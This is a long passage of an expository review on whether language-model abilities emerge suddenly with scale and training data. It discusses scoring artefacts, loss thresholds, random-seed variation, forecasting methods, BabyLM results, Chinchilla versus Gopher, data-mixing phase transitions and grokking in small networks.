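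The same arithmetic accounts for a well-known jump in GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the scores as 1% for the version with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. If every answer has three digits and the mistakes are independent, the accuracy on each digit is the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. From the second model to the third, the score for whole answers rises three times as fast per tenfold increase in size as it does from the first to the second, while accuracy per digit rises about a third more slowly. The apparent jump also spans a wide gap in size, because GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

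Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the same answers but counted how many digits were wrong, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, the large set of tests from which many of the claimed abilities came, more than 92% of those abilities appeared under just two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only when the model's most probable option is correct. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict enough scores.

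Some of the replacement scores used by Schaeffer and colleagues also have problems. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The survey also criticises their formula for finding jumps in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successive models would fall below its threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

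The two sides agree on a good deal. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can hide gradual progress. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was improving even in small models whose scores were still flat. But they noted that this improvement can't be used to predict when the score will start to rise. Exact matching is also often the measure people care about, since a program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies that in many of these cases, performance improves gradually until it reaches a useful level, rather than jumping sharply.

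### A threshold in the loss

The scoring argument can't explain a jump that still appears under a different scoring method. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported several such jumps in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted the results against pretraining loss rather than size or computation.

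The three models performed about equally well at the same loss, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more text. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were English and Chinese exam questions and school maths problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved.

Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with two smoother scores. The probability that the model gave to the right option also stayed flat until training loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth, improved before that threshold and faster after it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found a threshold on MMLU when they scored models by probability.

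This result means that data volume still matters, because the loss depends on both model size and the amount of training text. The Chinchilla formula can illustrate how a loss threshold translates into a data threshold. To reach a loss of 2.2, a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 65 billion tokens, and one with a billion parameters would need about 1.3 trillion. A model with fewer than about 370 million parameters would never reach it, however much text it was trained on. These figures are only an illustration, because losses measured on different collections of text aren't comparable. The real requirements were higher on Du and colleagues' text. They trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four harder tasks.

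The curves bend at 2.2. Performance is flat, then rises gradually without a jump, but extrapolating from the flat part would still fail to predict the rise.

### Opposite trends that cancel out

A model's score can stay flat while the model improves at predicting text. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, think this can happen because the average hides two opposite trends. They tested 56 models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty.

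As models grew, their performance on the hardest questions first fell and then rose. On the easiest questions, it rose, fell, and rose again. Below the threshold, these opposing trends roughly cancelled out, which kept the average nearly flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the size where performance on the easiest questions began its second rise.

One of the hard questions shows how a model can get worse as it grows. The question is which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics, and the right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave that option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% of a random guess. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be the answer without the "doesn't". A model that processes most of the sentence correctly but misses the negation does worse than one that guesses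 at random, and its score improves only once it also handles the negation.

Wu and Lo measured difficulty by how well the smaller models did. This partly determines how the difficulty groups compare below the threshold, but not whether their scores rise or fall with model size. The 56 models also came from many developers and differed in more than size. Wu and Lo's account fits some tasks better than others. On Persian questions, a smoother score alone removed the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but on MMLU and arithmetic a sharp rise remained.

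### Abilities that depend on the random start

Developers usually train only one large model of each size because training is so expensive. But each run starts from different random internal numbers, so a second run may turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in small networks. They trained the networks from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

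At many network sizes, the results split into two clusters. Some networks had learned a way of adding that worked for longer numbers, others had not, and few fell in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually. But the most common result, which a researcher with a single run is most likely to see, jumped from failure to success.

Training only one model at each size can make a steady rise in the chance of success look like a sudden new ability. Suppose that chance is 10% at the smallest of five sizes, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at the larger ones. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it.

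The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Adding longer numbers also required a minimum network size, though this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Networks with fewer than three layers never learned to do it, but some with three layers did it very well.

They also ran a version with real language models, varying the training data. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the last layers of each copy, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored at about 25% or above. A version three times as large needed a smaller share of questions.

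So more examples of a task, with the model held fixed, can turn an ability that appears by luck into one that appears every time. But most of these copies had learned little. Those near zero failed to give a valid option, and a model can score 25% just by picking one. The experiment also changed the share of task examples, not the total amount of text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a similar dependence in small models that compared countries by area. These models relied on shortcuts when 0.01% of their training text was about the task and learned the correct comparison at 0.1%.

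Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden abilities. They used Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies from throughout training. At each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, they compared ten models that had different random starts. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size gained the ability at very different points in training, though larger models gained it earlier on average.

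Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Several of the model's attention heads changed over the same interval. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier words, giving some of them more weight than others. These heads spread their weight almost evenly before the jump, but afterwards some concentrated on the preceding token and others on the number to be copied.

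To test whether the heads caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy of the model saved just before the jump and imposed the later attention patterns on the 16 heads that mattered most. This alone recovered most of the ability. The jump is therefore a change in the model and not only in its score, and it coincides with a change of method, from an unfocused average to a procedure for copying. The evidence covers small models and simple tasks, and the jump occurs during training, at a point that varies with the random start. The evidence doesn't show that a collection of text above a certain size produces the new method.

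### What complexity scientists ask for

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute and Johns Hopkins, object to calling a jump in a score "emergence". In their field, the word means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a shorter description. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its mass, volume and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Fluid behaviour is emergent because it allows this shorter description, which doesn't have to appear suddenly.

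"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" lists five conditions for calling an ability emergent, at least some of which should hold. Adding components may give the system a new internal organisation. The system may go through a rapid change, like freezing, that calls for a new description. It may compress what it has learned and use the compressed form. It may find new basic elements in which to encode regularities. Finally, what it learns from one task may help it with others. A model's exam score could rise from 25% to 70% without any of these conditions holding, for instance if the model had merely stored more facts.

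A language model also differs from a crystal or a gas in the source of its order. In physics, complicated behaviour arises from simple parts that follow simple rules, whereas a language model takes in an enormous amount of structured human knowledge, and training adjusts each of its parameters individually. Krakauer and colleagues think that "learned" or "trained" often describes the result well enough, and that claiming emergence in such a system requires evidence about its internal mechanism as well as its behaviour.

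The philosopher Vladimír Havlík disagrees. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that an ability such as recognising a cat belongs to the network as a whole, not to any neuron or layer, and is therefore emergent. He adds that networks are extremely sensitive to their starting point. In one experiment he cites, changing a single internal number by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as restarting from new random values. This fits the results on random restarts, but it mainly shows that the outcome of training is hard to predict, which doesn't make that outcome a new kind of thing. Havlík's definition also covers nearly everything a network learns, at any size and with any amount of data, so it doesn't distinguish gradual improvement from the change of state that Cukier described.

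Krakauer and colleagues' standard is the more useful one for judging a claim about data, because it requires evidence that could reveal a change of method. The attention patterns in Pythia partly meet it. For most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, the only evidence is a curve of performance against scale.

### Forecasting from models that fail

If abilities can appear with a small increase in scale, testing the current model is weak evidence of what the next one can do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, makes this point about safety tests that developers run partway through training. Researchers have therefore looked for early signs of an ability in models that still fail at the task.

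Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. They took saved copies of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on school maths problems, exam questions and two other tasks. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, so the ability appeared earlier. More fine-tuning examples moved this point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described the movement with a formula:

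E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants that the researchers fit to the results. Reducing D to the few examples in a prompt then gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. In the best cases, it worked using only models trained with a quarter of the computation at which the ability appeared. This is a short range for a forecast, because developers often increase computation more than fourfold between generations.

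Wu and Lo used their two opposite trends to make forecasts. They fitted one curve to results on the easy questions and another to results on the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, then extended both curves and averaged them. On three tests, this predicted the rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve. But they chose the shapes of their curves after seeing how performance changed in each group of questions, so the method still needs to be tested on a task whose outcome is unknown.

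*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how often the simplest approach, extending the trend on a task, works. It revisits 46 tasks from an earlier study that related performance to pretraining loss. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to judge, or showed no trend.

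The trends also depended on the details of the experiment. On a set of common-sense questions, models in one study alternately improved and worsened, while models in another study, which offered a different number of answer options, improved steadily. Which of two training collections looked better for a question-answering task depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or computer code.

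Other researchers have had more success when they controlled training conditions more tightly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in training computation, as long as the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed. This is compatible with the finding of Lourie and colleagues, who compared models trained on different collections of text and under different conditions. Forecasters comparing models from several companies face the same variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that training after the pretraining stage can bring out latent abilities, so models built with similar computation may perform very differently.

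*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) contains the most successful forecasts so far. The paper made the tests easier by degrees so that even weak models would score above zero. One method shows the model a worked solution with some words hidden. Another shows only the first part of the solution. A third adds a stronger model's outputs, with an adjustable weight, to those of the model being tested.

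Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, and a hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore describe both with one S-shaped curve:

accuracy = L + (A − L) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

C is the logarithm of the model's training computation or size, H is the amount of help, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ set its position and steepness. The full version also sets a minimum score. Because C and H are part of the same sum, small models with plenty of help reveal the part of the curve that large models reach without help. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for the original test.

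The main trial tested Delphi, a series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, on school maths problems. Every model trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest, trained with 10^23, scored 25.9%. This is an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition. Yet van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points using only models given hints and trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across five model families and three tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

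These results weaken the claim that such jumps are unpredictable in principle. The small models were already improving, but the original test was too hard to show it. The results also support Zhao and colleagues' warning about single runs. With one run at most sizes, the average forecast for Delphi was off by 10.2 points. With more random starts, the error fell to 3.3 points.

The method is limited to problems with worked solutions, and Delphi was the only one of the five families designed for studying scale. The main comparisons also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. The forecasts are therefore good evidence about how high a score will rise, but weaker evidence about whether an ability will appear at all. Delphi's curve is plotted against total computation, so it can't separate the effect of more text from that of a larger model.

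Another approach is to watch for the internal components that an ability needs. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings. All of them learned to continue a repeated pattern, but at different times. A simpler component, an attention head that attends to the preceding token, always formed first, and when it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired the ability. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training.

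Howe then built an artificial language in which that component was useful for another reason, and prevented the models from acquiring the full ability. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs, each time as a false alarm. Adding a check for the rest of the mechanism removed the false alarms. To use this method, a forecaster must therefore already know how the ability works inside a model, and researchers know that for only a few simple abilities. Methods based on test scores require less knowledge, but someone must still name the ability and write a test for it before it appears.

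## Language models that differ in how much text they read

The best-known sudden abilities appeared in model families that reveal little about the effect of the amount of text, because the models within each family were trained on about the same amount. Measuring that effect requires similar models trained on different amounts of text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared models trained on from one million to about 30 billion words.

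### From a million words to 30 billion

All the models follow the design of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Twelve of them learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each from 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. For the largest amount, Zhang and colleagues used the public version of RoBERTa, which learned from 30 billion words that also included news and web pages.

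They tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail, and only one is acceptable. For example, "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is acceptable but "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the average score of the three models at each of the four smaller sizes.

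| Kind of grammar | 1 million words | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This cat" but "these cats" | 61% | 91% | 94% | 96% | 97% | 92% |
| Subject and verb agreement | 53% | 78% | 84% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Island rules | 49% | 51% | 62% | 67% | 81% | 85% |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 66% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| All 67 tests | 59% | 72% | 78% | 82% | 85% | 89% |

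The models did almost all of their learning to match "this" and "these" with the right nouns between 1 and 10 million words of text. Such pairs are very common, and the two words are usually close together. Island rules restrict what a question can ask about. For instance, English speakers reject "What did Ann laugh because Tom dropped?", although they can work out what it means. These rules involve rarer sentences and words that are further apart, and the models did no better than guessing until they had read 100 million words. A researcher who tested only the two smallest amounts of text might have concluded that this kind of model can't learn island rules.

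Across all the tests, the first tenfold increase in text added 13 points, the second 6 and the third 3. The last increase, which was thirtyfold, added 4.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to extract grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal numbers. About 90% of the possible improvement came with the first 20 million words. The exception was a test that required common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Scores on this test rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

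The models also needed far more text for practical tasks than for grammar. The researchers fine-tuned each model on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and picking the likelier cause of an event. On most of them, the fitted performance curve rose fastest beyond a billion words, and at 30 billion, performance showed signs of levelling off on only one task.

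These late rises could be gradual or sudden, because no model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The estimated point of fastest improvement therefore depends on the S-shaped curve the researchers chose to fit. The largest collection is also more diverse than the others, and its news and web pages may have helped with common sense.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the delay. Common sense may take more text to learn than grammar. Or a model may represent grammar long before it uses it, in which case more text would change how the model solves a task.

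### What 100 million words can achieve

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on either 100 million or 10 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) covers the first year, when everyone used the same mixture of subtitles, conversation, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. The table compares the winning design, ELC-BERT, with Llama 2, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

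| Test | ELC-BERT, 10 million words | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | Llama 2, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Dialogue and questions | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Grammatical rule or surface clue | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The last test is directly relevant to whether a model changes its method. Researchers fine-tune a model to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fit two different rules. "The big dog barked" goes in one group and "A dog barked" in the other, so the model could look for an adjective or just for the word "the". Researchers then find out which rule it learned by testing it on new sentences such as "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the". A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface clue.

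According to earlier work that Warstadt and colleagues cite, models like RoBERTa needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules overall. This is some of the best evidence that more text can change a model's method. But ELC-BERT favoured grammatical rules with 10 million words, and did so more strongly than Llama 2, which had thousands of times more text. The amount of text needed therefore depends heavily on the model's design.

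ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall and Llama 2 scored 0.71, but Llama 2 would be slightly ahead without the test of grammatical rules. The organisers removed test questions containing words that were rare in the small training collection, which took away some of the advantage of training on a wider range of text. For the language understanding tests, they fine-tuned the small models but only gave Llama 2 examples in its prompt.

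A clearer gap appeared in the second year, when the challenge added a test of knowledge about the world, on which guessing scores 50% (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). The best model was trained on 100 million words and scored 58.4%, while most others scored close to 50%. The same model came within 2.5 points of people on grammar. Hu and colleagues think that the training text may not contain the necessary knowledge, or that current designs learn language more easily than facts about objects and their relations.

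The small models also struggled to learn a task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) had hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompts, but they report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that this ability did not appear reliably. They cite research showing that the attention heads it requires, which copy earlier patterns in a text, form only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That figure includes repeated text, so it doesn't establish how much different text a model needs.

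The results of one of their tests do resemble a sharp jump. The test compares the model's preferred past tenses for invented verbs, such as "veed", with people's. Scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training and then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorising verbs to applying a rule, but they did not test this. The scores also varied a lot between models. They come from successive points in the same training runs, so more text again meant more training steps.

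### Gopher and Chinchilla

At a much larger scale, the best-known comparison is between two models from DeepMind. In the early 2020s, developers spent most of their extra computation on larger models. The prevailing advice was that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. By that rule, DeepMind's own Gopher was about four times too large for its computing budget.

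Training Chinchilla took the same amount of computation as training Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on almost every test. It averaged 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-Bench, the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%. One of the larger gains, from 52.8% to 67.0%, was on trivia questions answered from memory without examples. Both models scored 81.8% on a test of everyday physical common sense. The higher scores show that Chinchilla is a better model, but not that it has a new kind of ability, since Gopher already did far better than chance on the exams.

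Chinchilla and Gopher differed in size as well as in how much text they read. Chinchilla had only a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which left computation for the extra text. According to the scaling law fitted in the same work, the additional text lowered the loss by 0.08 and the smaller size raised it by 0.03. The net fall is only about 2%, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in exam scores. Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), and its text was split into tokens slightly differently, which helped with mathematics and chemistry. Because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, its training data was also more likely to include some of the test material.

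Hoffmann and colleagues' result became the rule of thumb that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest training loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run. They therefore sometimes use more text to get the same ability at a lower price.

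### A sudden change from the mixture of text

In experiments that control the text language models are trained on, the clearest jump comes from changing the proportions of different kinds of text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

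A model with 410 million parameters was trained on text that included 1.28 million biographies. When the biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the text, it recalled almost none of the facts in them. At 40%, it got 80% of the facts right. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on fewer biographies, began to improve only when their share passed about 30%. A similar jump appeared when the share stayed fixed and the model grew. The jump also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it.

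More training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training at a 20% share to 512 billion tokens. Each biography had then appeared about 3,000 times, but the model had still memorized almost none of them.

They explain this by the model's limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training favours whatever reduces its average loss most, much as a hiker with a small rucksack packs the items that are most useful for their weight. The value of one more unit of capacity is:

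for biographies: r × p

for web text: (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

Here r is the biographies' share of the text, and p is how often each fact comes up within them. M is the capacity already devoted to web text, and A and α are constants of the scaling law for web text. The value of storing biographies stays constant until the model has stored them all, while the value of learning more about web text shrinks as M grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. An ideal model therefore uses all its capacity for web text until the two values are equal, then starts storing biographies. A slightly larger r can allow the model to reach that point, so that it goes from storing almost none of the biographies to storing most of them.

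The theory predicts how often a fact must appear before a model of a given size learns it. This minimum frequency should be proportional to 1 / M^(α+1), where M now stands for the model's total capacity. On the web text, α was about 0.28, so doubling a model's size should divide the minimum by about 2.4. In the experiments, the factor was about 2.2. Jumps of this kind are therefore predictable, although someone who tested only small models would not see them.

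Another experiment comes closer to varying data volume itself. The researchers kept the length of training and the biographies' total share fixed, but removed some of the people so that each remaining biography appeared more often. With 720,000 of the 1.28 million people left in, the 410-million-parameter model learned about 40% of all the facts in the original set. With 800,000, it learned almost none. The model learned far less from a modestly larger number of different examples because each one appeared too rarely.

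The results fit the *sharp jump* reading well, but the jump depends much more on how often each fact appears relative to everything else than on the total amount of text. If so, a developer who adds web pages to a collection without adding biographies could prevent a model of the same size from learning facts about some people that it would otherwise have learned.

The effect extends beyond memorised facts. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps when they mixed in examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points. They expect the jumps to be less visible in ordinary text, where facts differ in difficulty and frequency and so cross their thresholds at different times. A test of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families is consistent with this, since larger models generally gave correct information about subjects that were more obscure.

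### When the text already covers every task

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted in 2024 that larger collections of text would keep bringing new abilities. They pointed out that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, but no comparable law covers the abilities people care about. They argued that if models learn only tasks represented in their training text, more text will stop helping once it adds no new tasks. They considered the evidence incomplete but leaned towards this view.

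Some of the results on grammar fit their argument. Ten million words contain plenty of examples of "this cat" and "these cats", and another 30 billion words added only 6 points. But the experiments with biographies show that training data can contain thousands of examples of a task without the model learning it. The examples must be frequent enough for a model of that size. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) similarly describes models learning common correlations first and rarer, more complex ones later.

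If a model of fixed size stops improving, it may have run out of capacity before learning many of the tasks in its text. A larger model could then learn more from the same collection. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit would apply only once the model had learned everything that could be learned from the text. The SuperGLUE scores were still rising at 30 billion words.

Some tasks also change faster than anyone can collect examples. In *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem*, Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer (2025) argue that more data suits translation because language has stable patterns and developers know what kind of text they are missing. They think more data is less helpful for detecting misinformation, because new techniques keep making old examples less useful. The distinction is useful because a dataset can cover nearly all of translation but can't include misinformation that hasn't appeared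 yet, though they offer no experiments.

### Repeated and carefully chosen text

Another objection is that developers can make do with much less text if they use it better, most simply by repeating it. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Raffel and others at Google, in which a model trained on about 500 million words, repeated until it had processed 34 billion tokens, did about as well on practical tasks as one trained on 34 billion words of different text. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that such tasks need billions of words. The models in the two studies differed in design, but Zhang and colleagues also stopped training early, so their models with less text may have had less training too.

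BabyLM has since tested how much repetition helps. In 2024, entries that used more computation scored higher, and the organisers noticed that the best models made many passes over their text, so in 2025 they limited the total number of words a model could process. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current limits for English as 100 million words processed from a collection of 10 million, or a billion from a collection of 100 million. Under the limit, computation was no longer strongly related to scores in the text-only contests. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't directly restrict computation, so entries could still use more of it on each word. This suggests that much of the earlier benefit came from the extra passes. But repetition helps only up to a point, since Kim and colleagues found that even unlimited computation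 couldn't fully make up for having a fixed amount of text.

Choosing the text carefully also helps. In 2024, BabyLM let researchers build their own collections, and models trained on these scored 4.8 points higher on average, after allowing for the other methods used. Some of this text came from GPT-4, which had itself learned from an enormous collection, so models trained on it benefited indirectly from more text than they read. Ordering the text, such as from easy to hard, was the most popular idea in all three years but mostly failed to improve scores.

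Gu and colleagues show why a better collection can have such a large effect. They took Wikipedia biographies, which made up 10% of a training mixture, and added short versions containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When the short versions amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The short versions contained only facts already in the biographies, but stated them in fewer words, so each fact appeared more often in training.

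So far, neither approach has given the small models much knowledge of the world. In the 2025 challenge, scores on that test were again close to 50%, even though researchers could choose any 100 million words they liked.

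## Small networks that switch from memorising to generalising

A large language model learns so many things at once that researchers can rarely tell whether more text changed its method or only made the old method more accurate. This is easier to check on small artificial tasks, where researchers can work out beforehand how a network would answer a new question if it had only memorised examples, and how it would answer if it had learned the rule. These experiments give the clearest evidence for the *change of method* reading.

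### Filling in an arithmetic table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to complete arithmetic tables. In one table, the numbers wrap around at 97, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, and each entry is one number divided by another. The network received every number as a separate symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

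The network had about 400,000 parameters and got nearly all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it still did barely better than guessing on the equations held out from training. Its score on these then began to climb, reaching nearly 100% after about a million steps. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking". They had left out weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, to show how long the delay can last.

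The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25 to 30% of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table increased the time they took to learn the rule by 40 to 50%. At that rate, learning the rule would take five to eight times as long with five points less data. Memorising took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps whatever the size of the training set. More data didn't always help. On one complicated formula, the networks only memorised, even with 95% of the table.

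Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that such networks learn for addition. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2. The network combines the two rotations with a school identity:

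cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by examining the network's internal numbers and removing parts of the computation to see what failed. The network had therefore switched from looking up answers to calculating them.

Researchers could see that networks learned to generalise on multiplication, but not how. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the difficulty to a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. With a better tool, the networks turn out to use the addition rule with one more step. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3. For example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2, and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does.

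The network changes more gradually on the inside than its test score does. Nanda and colleagues found that the rule develops gradually after the network has memorised its examples, and that the memorised answers disappear only later. Most of the switch from memorising to using the rule therefore happens while the score is still flat.

### A critical number of examples

The jump in these experiments comes with more training on the same data. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) varied the number of examples instead. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models, to do addition with numbers that wrap around at 113. There are 12,769 possible equations.

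With 1,000 or 1,500 training equations, the network memorised them all but got fewer than half of the test equations right. With about 2,000, it memorised the training equations within the first 500 steps and got nearly 100% of the test equations right after about 3,500. With much more data, it learned the rule in about 500 steps, almost as soon as it had memorised the examples. Every step used the whole training set, so networks with more data didn't get more steps.

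A sceptic could reply that the networks with smaller training sets only needed longer training. If the rate Power and colleagues measured also held here, a network that needed 3,500 steps with 2,000 equations would need about 15,000 with 1,500. A researcher who stopped training at 10,000 steps would find a threshold above 1,500 equations, but longer training would have lowered it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the best explanation of this switch in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Weight decay favours whichever method gives confident correct answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with every added example, because the network has to store each one. The rule needs weights of the same size for 500 equations as for 5,000. Weight decay therefore favours memorising when the training set is small and the rule when it is large, and at some critical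 size the two methods need equally large weights.

This explanation implies that a network which has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples. When Varma and colleagues tested this, the network's test accuracy fell from perfect to poor, which they call "ungrokking". Lack of training time can't explain the drop, because the network had already learned the rule. They also predicted that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size would end up with a mixture of the two methods. One such network levelled off at 83% accuracy, so even here the switch happens over a range of dataset sizes rather than at a single point.

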